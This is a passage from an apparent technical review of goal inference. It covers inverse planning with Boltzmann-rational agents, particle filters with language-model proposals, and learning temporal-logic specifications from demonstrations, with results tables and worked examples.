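|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems (3 goals) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Block Words (5 goals) | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Intrusion Detection (20 goals) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

The standard method was faster and more accurate on Taxi, which has only 125 states. It did no better than guessing on Intrusion Detection, in which an agent attacks a set of computer servers and there are about 10³⁰ states. It failed largely because its computation had not converged, so these failures are not evidence that the Boltzmann rule describes agents badly. The oracle version beat SIPS in all four tasks at this stage, although SIPS was ahead in three of them after a quarter of a path. The oracle can't run live because an observer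 doesn't know the path beforehand.

Comparisons with people address the objection about mistakes more directly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to infer goals from ten paths through a maze in which locked doors block the way to gems and each key works once. Six of the paths were inefficient or ended in failure. People's answers correlated at 0.89 with those from SIPS and at 0.51 with those from the oracle version. In one path, the agent collected a key, then turned back to fetch a second key that it needed for the blue gem. People and SIPS switched their guess to the blue gem, but the oracle version kept giving a high probability to the yellow one, because a Boltzmann agent is fairly likely to undo its own steps.

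*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extended the model to three sources of error: bad plans, slips in carrying them out, and temporary confusion about the goal. In its clearest example, an agent spends a key on the first of two doors to the red gem and then has no key for the second. As soon as the first door opened, people inferred that the agent wanted the red gem, although they could see that it would fail. At that moment, the Boltzmann model lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach. When an action makes a goal unreachable, the cost-to-go becomes effectively infinite, so the Boltzmann rule gives that action almost no chance under that goal.

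Over 16 paths through this maze, the extended model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.87. On the paths where the agent only slipped and then corrected itself, models with only random action noise did slightly better. The Boltzmann rule thus describes slips reasonably well but short-sightedness poorly. An agent can also make mistakes about the goal itself, as when it tries to spell "pear" with lettered blocks and stacks "paer". People recognised the intended word as soon as all four letters were in place. The extended model allows for such mistakes by letting the agent briefly replace its goal with a scrambled version.

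Modelling an agent's short-sightedness helps only if the observer is roughly right about how the agent plans. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated Block Words paths from agents that judged their distance from the goal more crudely than SIPS assumed, accuracy fell from 87 to 43 per cent. On paths that five people produced, accuracy was 73 per cent in Block Words and 79 per cent in the maze, so the assumed planner matched human planning at least tolerably well. If an observer could assume any planner, any behaviour could be reconciled with any goal.

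### Inferring invented goals from ball shots

These experiments on mistakes all used lists of 3 to 20 goals chosen by the researchers. The successor to the bedroom-games study applied inverse planning to goals that people had made up. Davidson and colleagues built a computer game in which a player chooses the power and angle to launch a ball into a level with objects such as bins, conveyor belts and portals. Participants invented a goal for each of five levels, set its points, and recorded at least six attempts. One goal gave ten points for landing the ball in the top bin and five for getting it over the conveyor belts without hitting the portal, and subtracted five for hitting the portal. A language model translated each goal into a program that produces rewards, and the researchers checked and corrected these drafts. The final set had 394 goals.

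Planning is simple in this design because each attempt consists of one decision. With 100 power settings and 360 angles, there are 36,000 possible shots. The researchers simulated all of them and scored each one with every goal's program. They smoothed the scores so that a near miss shared some of the credit of a successful shot beside it, since a player who aims for the bin and misses usually lands the shot close to it. A softmax turned the smoothed scores into probabilities, and each candidate goal's score was the product of the probabilities of the player's recorded shots under that goal.

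The researchers left out goals with fewer than six recorded attempts and goals for which at most one attempt had scored any points, leaving 354. From each version of a level they repeatedly drew sets of two to eight goals, gave the method the attempts at one of them, and had it pick the matching goal. Its accuracy was well above chance for every set size, with chance ranging from 50 per cent for two goals to 12.5 per cent for eight. With four goals, it beat chance on every version of every level.

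Each shot carried only a little information. On goals held out from the fitting, the average negative log-probability per shot was 9.61, compared with 10.49 for choosing uniformly among the 36,000 shots. A player's typical shot was therefore about 2.4 times as probable under the player's own goal as under random play. Six shots together can still clearly favour one goal over another. Davidson and colleagues suggest the fit is loose partly because their method assumes every attempt aims for the best score, whereas people may demonstrate a range of outcomes on purpose.

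The test was easier than open-ended goal inference because the true goal was always on the list, and the method never had to come up with a program of its own. Dropping the goals that players almost never scored on probably also removed some of the hardest cases. The method used no prior, so it gave a long, peculiar program the same starting probability as a short, ordinary one.

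## Proposing goals when the list is too long to enumerate

In the ball-launching study, the observer picked from a short list that always included the right goal. A grammar instead generates millions of expressions, and an observer who can't score them all has to choose which ones to score.

### The cost of checking every goal

Exact Bayesian inference scores every candidate. If there are G goals, the agent has taken T steps, and simulating its planning for one goal takes up to B units of computation per step, the total computation is proportional to G × B × T. This is linear in G, but G often grows exponentially with quantities such as goal length. In the Block Words scenarios of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a handful of lettered blocks could spell between 145 and 807 English words. Scoring all of them on a laptop took about 7 seconds per observed action with a fast planner and 38 seconds with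 a more careful one. At ten milliseconds per goal, scoring the 2.3 million office-grammar expressions shorter than the robot's goal would take more than six hours per action.

The alternative is a proposal distribution Q(g), a cheap rule for generating goals that are likely to matter given what the agent has just done. Someone who sees the office robot stop at the coffee machine thinks of goals that involve coffee. The observer draws a few goals from Q and gives each one an importance weight:

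w(g) = P(g) × P(actions | g) / Q(g)

The numerator is the usual Bayesian score, the prior times the fit. The denominator corrects for how often Q generates the goal. Suppose the office robot has made the same trip four times. With the length prior and β = 1, "machine, then office" is about 3 times as probable as "office only". Suppose also that Q generates "machine, then office" nine times as often, because the trips include a stop at the machine. If the observer weighted each draw by prior and fit alone, the longer goal would seem about 27 times as probable. Dividing by Q cancels the factor of nine and returns the ratio to about 3.

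This correction works on average for any Q that gives some probability to every goal the actions support, since it can't reweight a goal that is never drawn. If Q rarely generates a goal, that goal takes about 1/Q(g) draws to appear and then gets a very large weight, so estimates from a few draws can be far off.

### A particle filter for open-ended goals

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add importance weights to SIPS, their 2020 algorithm, so that it no longer needs a fixed list of goals. Statisticians call a method of this kind a particle filter, and each of its weighted hypotheses a particle. After each observed action, the filter carries out these steps:

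1. Draw N new goals from Q, which depends on the current state and the latest action.
2. For each new goal, simulate how an agent pursuing it would have planned at every step since the start.
3. Give each new goal the weight above, using all the actions so far.
4. For each goal kept from earlier, update the simulated plan by one step.
5. Multiply that goal's old weight by the probability of the latest action under the updated plan.
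6. Draw N particles from the whole collection, old and new, with probabilities proportional to their weights.
7. Merge particles that hold the same goal and add up their weights.

The result is a list of at most N goals with their probabilities, and the amount of computation depends on N instead of G. Replaying the whole history for every new goal could make the running time grow with the square of T, but the program reuses earlier calculations, so in practice it grows roughly in proportion to T.

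In Block Words, Q completes partial words using a model of which letters tend to follow which, fitted to English word frequencies. Usually it tries to complete the tower that the agent has just added to. If those letters don't look like part of a word, Q checks whether the agent moved a block to reach one underneath, and if that fails, it picks another tower. The same word can arise from different towers, so the filter can't easily compute the exact probability of proposing it. Instead, it divides by the probability of the word given the tower Q picked, which gives the right correction on average.

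Suppose the agent puts "i" on top of a tower that reads "nk". The proposal generates "pink", and the filter gives it a high weight. If the agent then puts "t" on top of the "p" block, "pink" is still a natural way to complete "ink", but an agent spelling "pink" would have no reason to cover the "p". The weight of "pink" drops, and resampling will probably remove it.

### How people guessed the words

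The researchers tested the filter against people on 16 scenarios. In some, completing the letters was enough to find the word. In others, the letters suggested a word that would have made the agent's moves irrational, or early moves pointed to the wrong word, or the true word was uncommon ("aft", "chump", "wizard" or "banish"). Each of 100 participants saw eight scenarios. At several points in each one, they typed in as many guesses as they liked and removed those they no longer believed. To discourage long lists, the researchers paid less for a correct guess when a participant had more guesses. They excluded 175 of the 800 responses because participants had never updated their guesses or had only added to them.

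The researchers compared each model with people using intersection over union. For each word, they took the model's probability and people's probability, then divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with no words in common score 0. The table shows results with the fast planner and, for the two sampling methods, 50 particles.

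| Method | Overlap with people's guesses | Average probability given to the true word | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference over all words | 0.31 | 0.153 | 7.3 |
| Particle filter | 0.34 | 0.178 | 0.95 |
| Letter cues alone, without planning | 0.32 | 0.146 | 0.003 |

The filter's overlap was 0.33 to 0.36 across all particle counts, compared with 0.30 to 0.32 for cues alone. Two particles gave the closest match to people. The differences are small, and the researchers had tuned the models' settings to make their answers resemble people's. But one half of the participants overlapped with the other by only 0.44, so no model could have scored much higher than that.

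The methods differ more clearly in individual scenarios. In one, the agent stacked "m" on "f", which made "make" and "fake" less likely than "take". People, exact inference and the filter all accounted for this, but inference from cues alone did not. In a scenario with misleading early moves, people and the two-particle filter still gave high probability to "atom" and "custom" after eight actions. With more particles, the filter mostly avoided this mistake because it kept proposing new words, whereas people held on to their early guesses for longer.

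The filter gave more probability to the true word than exact inference did, which is odd because it approximates the same calculation. It probably did so because a small sample stays biased towards the proposal, and the letter cues favored the true word in most of these scenarios. They did not favor "chump", and the moves also suggested "jump" and "hump". Most people didn't think of "chump" until the twelfth and last action, and the two-particle filter usually missed it too. Exact inference gave it substantial probability by the tenth action, even though the prior treated it as a rare word. More evidence can make up for a goal's low prior probability, but a goal with a low proposal probability may never be scored.

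### Language models that generate goals

Letter statistics are no help in guessing what someone is doing in a kitchen, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed getting the equivalent statistics from language models. Several recent systems use language models to generate goals directly.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* does this for a robot arm that learns tasks from one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, writes Python programs that each describe a possible intention, such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order". Each program takes a scene and outputs a task specification in a small language with three constructions, for making certain facts true, doing several things in order, and keeping a constraint satisfied while doing something.

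A planner then scores each program. It checks that the demonstration satisfies the specification, compares the demonstrator's strategy with other ways of doing the same task, and estimates how much the specification narrows down the possible movements. If someone carries a mug upright to a coaster, and few efficient movements would have kept it upright by chance, "on the coaster, kept upright" becomes more probable relative to "on the coaster". The vision-language model receives the scores, along with details such as which subgoal failed, and writes a revised set of programs.

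The researchers compared this with the same kind of model revising its own programs without the planner's scores. The simulated benchmark had 35 tasks in which an agent slides shapes around a table. Some were purely spatial, and others also involved counting or conditions such as "if there is a triangle". The results table shows how often the inferred program produced the right behaviour in a new scene.

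| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner scores | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| Spatial and algorithmic | 3 | 24% | 14% |

Extra demonstrations helped much more when the planner scored the programs. On a real robot arm, the full system found the correct program for three of four tasks, while versions without the planner's scores found none. The full system's success rate in new scenes was 42 per cent after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three. Without the scores, the rate after three demonstrations was 10 per cent. With only four tasks, these percentages are imprecise.

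Unlike the particle filter, the system doesn't divide by the probability of proposing a program. The researchers acknowledge that their loop is not principled reweighting. Its final probabilities are relative only to the programs that the model happened to write.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model both to write 20 hypotheses about a person's preferences and to estimate how probable each action would be under each hypothesis. The method then applies Bayes' rule by ordinary arithmetic. In one test, an agent passed an open Chinese restaurant on the way to a Japanese one, found the Japanese one closed, and went back to eat Chinese food. The method gave 48 per cent probability to the hypothesis that the agent liked Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. The same language model,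 GPT-4o, gave that hypothesis 1 per cent when answering directly.

In a more open test, the method inferred the food preferences of a woman called Alice from four scenes in which she chose what to eat. In three of them, illness or a lack of options kept her from eating what she liked. The method gave 37 per cent probability to her two true preferences, Thai and Indian food, compared with 5 per cent from a direct answer, which favoured plain or comfort food. But the language model had written all 20 hypotheses before the first scene, so if Thai and Indian food had been missing from the list, nothing Alice did could have added them. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that a language model may propose stereotyped hypotheses about people, which inference could then entrench.

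In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write the rules of the environment and list the possible goals, and a Bayesian engine to do the inference. When judging which food truck a student preferred, the system's answers correlated at 0.75 with people's. When the language model did the inference itself, using the same rules and goals, the correlation fell to 0.19. Explicit inference clearly helps here, but the task descriptions already named the possible goals, so the study doesn't show that language models can propose unexpected ones.

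### Cooking with an unknown recipe

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that infers goals without a fixed list. The robot helps a person cook after hearing a vague preference such as "something sweet and healthy". After each action, a language model lists plausible dishes and scores how well each one fits the person's words and actions. The robot uses those scores to choose a helpful next step. If it is uncertain enough to justify an interruption, it asks the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, such as whether the dish should be warm or chilled.

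The researchers ran 967 simulated cooking sessions using 30 recipes, with and without giving the robot the recipe list. The table shows how often the robot's guess was right, averaged over the steps of a session, and how many unnecessary steps it took.

| Recipe list | Questions allowed | Top guess right | Right dish in top three | Unnecessary steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | No | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
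| Not given | Yes | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |
| Given | No | 62.5% | 88.9% | 1.9 |
| Given | Yes | 64.0% | 90.3% | 1.6 |

One rival method, from *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), represents a person's preferences as a changing set of goals written in ordinary language. Without the recipe list, it put the right dish in its top three 89.8 per cent of the time but took 13.4 unnecessary steps, partly because it uses only conversation and not the person's actions.

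Having the list more than halved the unnecessary steps, but it didn't help the robot keep the right dish among its top three guesses. Guessing should be harder when the set of goals is open-ended, but it probably wasn't in this case because all the recipes were ordinary pastas, stews, salads, oatmeals, smoothies and parfaits, which a language model would suggest anyway. The experiment shows that a language model can replace a list of familiar goals, but it doesn't test whether the model can recognise a dish that few people make.

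### Language models as judges of fit

A language model that both proposes and scores goals can also make errors in the scoring. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested scoring alone by supplying the candidate goals. They gave four language models a formal description of a planning problem, an average of about 14 candidate goals, and between 10 and 100 per cent of the agent's actions. They compared the models with a classical method that finds each goal's landmarks, the actions that any agent pursuing it must take, and counts how many have already happened. The table shows how often each method's top-rated goals included the true one.

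| Method | 10% of actions | 50% of actions | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS looks better than the landmark method on sparse evidence partly because it returned more goals, an average of 4.9 against 1.3 when given 10 per cent of the actions. GPT-4o hardly improved when it received ten times as much evidence, which suggests that it relied on how plausible each goal seemed in general. The models also tended to overlook candidates in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o favoured the first one. Qwen often returned no answer.

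The prompt may have made the models look worse because it asked for the scores before the explanation, which left some of them little room to reason first. Still, an observer who uses a language model both to list goals and to score them risks counting the model's expectations twice. A separate planner at least makes the score depend on the agent's actions.

### Goals that a proposer leaves out

A language model can propose a much wider range of candidates than a short list that a researcher wrote by hand, but any proposer covers a narrower range than an exhaustive search of a grammar, as "chump" shows. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* does some of both. Its proposer extends what a goal can refer to, because its Python programs can pick out objects by almost any property, and can even query the vision-language model about which objects are fluffy. But the grammar of tasks is unchanged, because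 every program must still express its goal through the three constructions and a fixed set of predicates, such as "in", "on" and "upright".

Generating more proposals is often a poor way to find the missing goals. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, analyse what happens when a few hypotheses receive most of the proposals. Suppose M hypotheses fit the data, and K of them receive a share α of the proposals. After N draws, the expected number of different hypotheses found is at most

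K + N(1 − α)

If 1,000 goals fit the behaviour and ten of them receive 99 per cent of the proposals, 1,000 draws will find at most 20 different goals on average, and 10,000 draws at most 110. Every proposal may fit the behaviour, so checking for fit would not reveal the problem.

Chen and colleagues tested seven language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, on three kinds of problem for which they could list every valid answer. In one kind, which closely resembles a goal grammar, the models had to propose formulas, built from operators such as "and", "or" and "not", that explain how two parents' traits determine their offspring's. The models often produced valid hypotheses but repeated themselves, and the more valid hypotheses there were, the smaller the share they found. Models trained to reason at length generally did better. Changing the sampling procedure to make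 the proposals more varied partly fixed these failures.

Revising the candidates in light of their scores should help too, but language models are biased when they revise. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) tested 11 of them on games in which a player proposes examples to discover a hidden rule. All 11 preferred examples that would confirm their current guess, and reducing this bias helped them find the rule. In similar games, *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) found that models often failed after making guesses that overlapped with the right rule but never matched it. The bias towards confirming examples matters most for systems that ask questions, like the cooking robot, because an observer who only watches behaviour can't choose the examples.

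Some behaviour may be explainable without a goal. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, ask a language model for programs that describe the behaviour itself, such as "wait for the green light, then go". They weight each program by how well it predicts the agent's actions, and allow a small probability of error at each step. The method predicted actions up to 50 per cent more accurately than its competitors. This lets an observer consider agents that follow a routine, but the observer can't tell from the routine alone what an agent would do if it stopped working.

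An observer can give every goal in the grammar a nonzero probability of being proposed by mixing two sources, for example drawing nine goals in ten from a language model and one in ten from the grammar's own random process. The importance weights then remain valid for every expression. But longer goals take far more draws to find. The office grammar generates a particular three-symbol goal with probability 10⁻³, so that goal would appear about once in 10,000 draws even if the language model never produced it. The robot's full goal has nine symbols and would take about ten billion draws, or somewhat fewer counting equivalent expressions. The mixture therefore helps find short, odd goals that the language model misses, but it is almost no practical help with long ones.

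## Goals written in temporal logic

Random draws from a grammar seldom produce a long goal. When goals are formulas with an exact meaning, an observer can search for them more directly, either by translating that meaning into constraints for a solver or by calculating how often a trace would satisfy each formula by chance. Much of this research uses LTLf, the same logic as the office grammar.

### Checking a formula on a trace

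In LTLf, F ("eventually") and G ("always") are abbreviations defined using U ("until"): F φ means true U φ, and G φ means ¬F ¬φ. The "f" stands for "finite". Amir Pnueli's original 1977 logic describes systems that run forever, but an observer's recordings end, which changes what some formulas mean. At the last step of a trace, X ¬o is false because there is no next step, while ¬X o is true. Over finite traces, G F o and F G o both mean that the trace ends in the office, but over infinite traces G F o means only that the robot is in the office infinitely often.

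On a smaller map, the office adjoins the coffee machine. One robot visits the machine and then the office, giving the trace {}, {c}, {o}. Another visits them in the reverse order, giving {}, {o}, {c}. The table shows whether the intended goal is true (1) or false (0) at each of the three steps.

| Part of the formula | Machine first | Office first |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 |
| o | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 |
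| d | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| F o | 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 |
| c ∧ F o | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 |
| F(c ∧ F o) | 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 |
| ¬d | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| G ¬d | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬d | 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 |

Each row follows from the rows above it, and the first digit of the bottom row shows whether the whole trace satisfies the goal. The first robot achieved the goal and the second did not.

How an observer can infer a formula from traces depends on the kind of traces available. The observer may have traces labeled good or bad, only good traces, or unlabeled traces from an agent that sometimes fails.

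### Traces labelled good and bad

Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, hand the labelled problem to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values for many variables under a list of constraints. Their algorithm works like this:

1. Fix a number of nodes n, starting at 1.
2. Create variables for the formula's shape: which symbol each node carries, and which lower-numbered nodes are its children. Constraints allow one symbol and one set of children per node.
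3. Create variables for the entries of a truth table like the one above, one for each node, trace and step. Constraints make the entries follow the operators' meanings. If node 4 is "not" and its child is node 2, for instance, their entries must differ at every step.
4. Require the top node to be true at the start of every good trace and false at the start of every bad one.
5. If the solver finds suitable values, read the formula off them. If it finds none, add 1 to n and try again.

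The first formula found is therefore a smallest one. (Neider and Gavran count a repeated part once, so their sizes can be lower than the tree sizes used so far.) The search always ends if no trace in the sample is both good and bad, because some formula can then spell out, step by step, where each good trace departs from each bad one. Such a formula merely memorises the data, so Neider and Gavran look for a small one.

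The smallest formula that fits the examples can still be the wrong goal. If the machine-first trace above is good and the office-first trace is bad, the smallest separating formula is X c, "the robot is at the machine on the second step". Adding the good trace {}, {}, {c}, {o} rules out X c, but two formulas of size 3 still fit, X ¬o ("not in the office on the second step") and F G o ("ends in the office"). Adding the bad trace {}, {}, {o} rules out both, and then no formula smaller than size 4 fits. One formula of size 4 that fits is ¬o U c, "stay out of the office until reaching the machine". This is close to the intended goal, but a robot could satisfy it without ever going to the office.

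Neider and Gavran tested the algorithm on 192 samples generated from common formula patterns. It often ran out of time when the traces in a sample had more than about 2,000 steps in total. A second version finds formulas for small subsets of the traces and joins them in a decision tree. With its best settings, it finished all 192 samples, taking 21 seconds per sample on average. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as the smallest formulas for the same samples, though about 70 per cent were the same size.

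Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, also use a satisfiability solver, and search for formulas through an automaton that accepts the same traces. They use the method to tell agents apart by how each characteristically performs a task, and in a learner that can query an oracle.

Deciding whether any formula up to a given size separates the good traces from the bad is NP-complete. *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) proves this for formulas with any number of two-argument operators. A computer can check a proposed formula quickly, but no algorithm finds one in polynomial time for every sample unless P = NP. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) shows that small vocabularies do not help much. For formulas without "not" or "until", the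 problem is already NP-complete when the only operators are F and ∧, the ones needed for "machine, then office", and three different symbols can occur in the traces. It becomes easy only for vocabularies that contain none of four pairs: X with ∧, X with ∨, F with ∧, and G with ∨. The paper adds that exponential running time is unavoidable unless P = NP. This is a stronger claim than NP-completeness, which does not rule out growth rates between polynomial and exponential.

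More traces do not always settle which formula is right. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) shows that, for most fragments of the logic, no finite set of labelled finite traces singles out one meaning. If the longest recording has 20 steps, "reach the office eventually" and "reach the office within 20 steps" give the same label to every recording. A learner that prefers small formulas will pick the first, because the second has to list all the steps.

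That preference can also select a formula that differs from what someone meant. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that moves between regions A, B and a dangerous region R. In the good trace it visits A and then stays in B, and in the bad trace it goes from B to R and never leaves. A learner may return "start in A, then stay in B", which separates the two traces but does not mention R. The paper's tool lets the user constrain the formula's form, for example by requiring it to mention R or begin with the operator G.

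### Good traces alone

Without examples of bad traces, the smallest formula consistent with the demonstrations is useless. Every trace satisfies c ∨ ¬c, so that formula fits any set of demonstrations. A prior that favours short formulas makes the problem worse, because a yes-or-no test of fit gives stricter formulas no credit to offset their length.

The size principle, from Joshua Tenenbaum's work on how people learn concepts, favors stricter goals that fit the demonstrations. It assumes that a demonstrator is equally likely to pick any trace the goal permits, so each trace has probability 1/M if the goal permits M of them. A demonstration that satisfies both a goal permitting 10 traces and a goal permitting 1,000 is therefore 100 times as likely under the first, and three such demonstrations are a million times as likely. One demonstration that breaks the stricter goal counts heavily against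 it.

Counting permitted traces is usually impractical. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, which extends their 2018 model, count clauses instead. Every candidate joins three kinds of clause with "and":

- G τ, for a condition τ that must always hold
- π → F ω, where ω means that a subtask is complete and π that it is required
- π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁), for a subtask that must come before another

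N such clauses have 2ᴺ combinations of true and false, and only one makes the whole formula true. Treating the combinations as equally likely gives the ratio

P(trace | φ₁) / P(trace | φ₂) = 2^N₁ / 2^N₂ if the trace satisfies both formulas

P(trace | φ₁) / P(trace | φ₂) = 2^N₁ / ε if it satisfies φ₁ but not φ₂

where ε is small. They set it so that one demonstration that breaks a formula cancels the support of four that satisfy it.

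For the office robot, the ordered goal has four clauses, G ¬d, F c, F o and ¬o U c, so N = 4. Dropping the ordering clause, ¬o U c, gives N = 3. Each machine-first trip therefore favours the ordered goal by 2 to 1, compared with 1.37 to 1 for inverse planning on the original office map. Counting clauses doesn't use the map, so it needs no planner, but it can suggest a requirement when the robot only took a convenient route.

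Shah and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In a simulation, an agent visited marked points while avoiding threats. When three of the five points had a fixed order, the true formula was among the five most probable after ten or more demonstrations. For comparison, they tried a likelihood that gives every satisfied formula the same credit, and it favoured simple formulas that carried little information.

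In the second task, six people laid a dinner table 71 times, with eight pieces to place and a centrepiece to avoid. The true rules were that hands stay clear of the centrepiece, that every required piece reaches its place, and that the large plate goes down before the small one and the small one before the bowl. With a prior that grouped the pieces into separate sequences, the true formula was always among the top five. With a second prior, which favoured longer sequences, the method also inferred a rule that the fork goes down before the spoon. The participants had not been asked to follow this order, but they did so in all but four of the 71 demonstrations.

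The third task was to classify 24 simulated air-combat missions that an expert had marked as achieving or failing three objectives. On missions held out from training, the method scored 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1. Neural networks scored 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48 because they simply predicted the more common outcome. But the method's formula for "lose no more than a quarter of friendly aircraft" also required shooting down 75 per cent of the enemy and releasing weapons. Those events often accompanied success without being part of the objective, so the method made the same kind of error as it had with the fork and the spoon.

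### Comparing the agent with a random one

A clause should count for little if an agent would satisfy it anyway. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* puts this into the score. Let p be the share of the N demonstrations that satisfy a goal, and q the probability that an agent choosing its actions uniformly at random would satisfy it. A goal with p below q gets probability zero, and otherwise the logarithm of its relative probability is

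N × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

With five demonstrations the score behaves as follows.

| Demonstrations that satisfy the goal | Random agent satisfies it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | always ("always true") | 0 |
| 5 of 5 | half the time | 3.5 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 time in 100 | 23.0 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 time in 100 | 15.9 |

When every demonstration succeeds, each one multiplies the goal's weight by 1/q. This is the size principle again, with a goal's size measured on the actual map. On a map with no decorations, the "no decorations" clause adds no weight, whereas the clause count would still double the goal's weight. The score also allows for an occasional failure, as the last row shows.

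The researchers tried it on the grid world with lava and recharging tiles, adding water and drying tiles. The robot already had to recharge while avoiding lava, and a person gave five demonstrations to convey one more rule. A small grammar over the four tile colours, with operators about the past such as "once" and "since", generated the candidate rules, and 930 remained after the researchers removed the trivially false ones.

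Computing q is slow, so the algorithm skips most of these computations. If one goal implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter goal has the lower q and scores at least as well. The algorithm therefore starts with the strictest candidates and computes q only when relaxing a goal allows another demonstration to satisfy it. It computed q 172 times, took 95 seconds, and found exactly the intended rule, that the robot must not recharge while wet.

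The same reasoning can favor a goal that is too strict. The strictest goal permits only the five recorded trips. Because the researchers treated all candidates as equally probable beforehand, this goal would have ranked first if the grammar had not been too small to express it.

### Agents that slip and recordings that err

The random-agent score assumes either that actions have certain results or that the agent fixes all its moves in advance. Otherwise it credits the agent with knowing how chance events will turn out. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, remove that assumption. Their agent receives a reward θ at the end of a trip if it has satisfied the goal and 0 otherwise, and it chooses each action by a close relative of the Boltzmann rule:

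Q(a, history) = the average of V(next history) over the possible results of action a

V(history) = ln Σ exp Q(a, history), summed over the available actions

P(a | history) = exp(Q(a, history) − V(history))

The observer picks θ so that the predicted success rate matches the observed one. The number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the trip, but many histories leave the agent with the same prospects. Merging those histories gives a structure that grows only linearly.

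They tested the model with six unlabelled demonstrations on a grid where the agent slips to the left one time in 32. In one demonstration the agent kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off. The table gives the logarithm of how many times more probable the demonstrations are under each goal than under random action.

| Goal | Score |
|---|---|
| Always true | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Eventually recharge | 5 |
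| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava, and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava, and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three (true goal) | 27 |

The true goal ranked first despite the failed attempt. It made the demonstrations about 160,000 times (e¹²) as probable as the next-best goal did. How much a clause helps depends on the other clauses. "Avoid lava" alone scores worse than no clause at all, but adding it to the other two raises the log-likelihood by 12.

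A second test used a single demonstration in which wind spoiled the agent's attempt to reach a yellow tile while avoiding red ones. The new model gave the true task more than three times the likelihood of each alternative, while the earlier model ranked it last. An observer can therefore learn a goal from a failed attempt, as people did when they watched an agent waste its key.

These tests compared only a few goals that the researchers had chosen, and left open how to decide which goals to score. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2021) searches much larger sets of goals, including finite automata, using an existing planner of this type and an existing algorithm that learns from labelled examples. The number of atoms was still small.

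An agent may also act correctly while a faulty sensor records the wrong thing. Earlier solver-based methods could tolerate some wrong labels, and *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations* (Kim et al., 2019) uses Bayes' rule to find formulas that separate two noisy sets of plans. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) deals with errors in the recordings by replacing each trace with a group of every trace that differs from it in at most k entries, where an entry is the value of one atom at one step. The learned formula must be true of at least one member of each good group and false of at least one member of each bad group, apart from a permitted share of exceptions. The groups grow quickly with k. The office robot's five-step trip has 15 entries, so its group has 16 members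 when k is 1 and 121 when k is 2.

The method did not recover the true formula in any of Fahim and colleagues' ten tests. Four of these used a heating and cooling system, where the rule was that whenever a room is occupied and hot, the air conditioning is on at the next step. In three of the four, the method returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied", which reverses the rule and omits the temperature. The method took between 6.5 and 73 seconds, while an earlier method took at most 8.2 but usually gave answers further from the truth. In the other six tests, on common patterns, they count five partial recoveries of the temporal structure, but two of the six learned formulas contain no temporal operator. For example, the method returned "not x₀ at the start" when the true formula was "never x₀". A likely cause is that the method tolerates errors, which lets more short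 formulas fit, and then returns the smallest.

### What templates gain and lose

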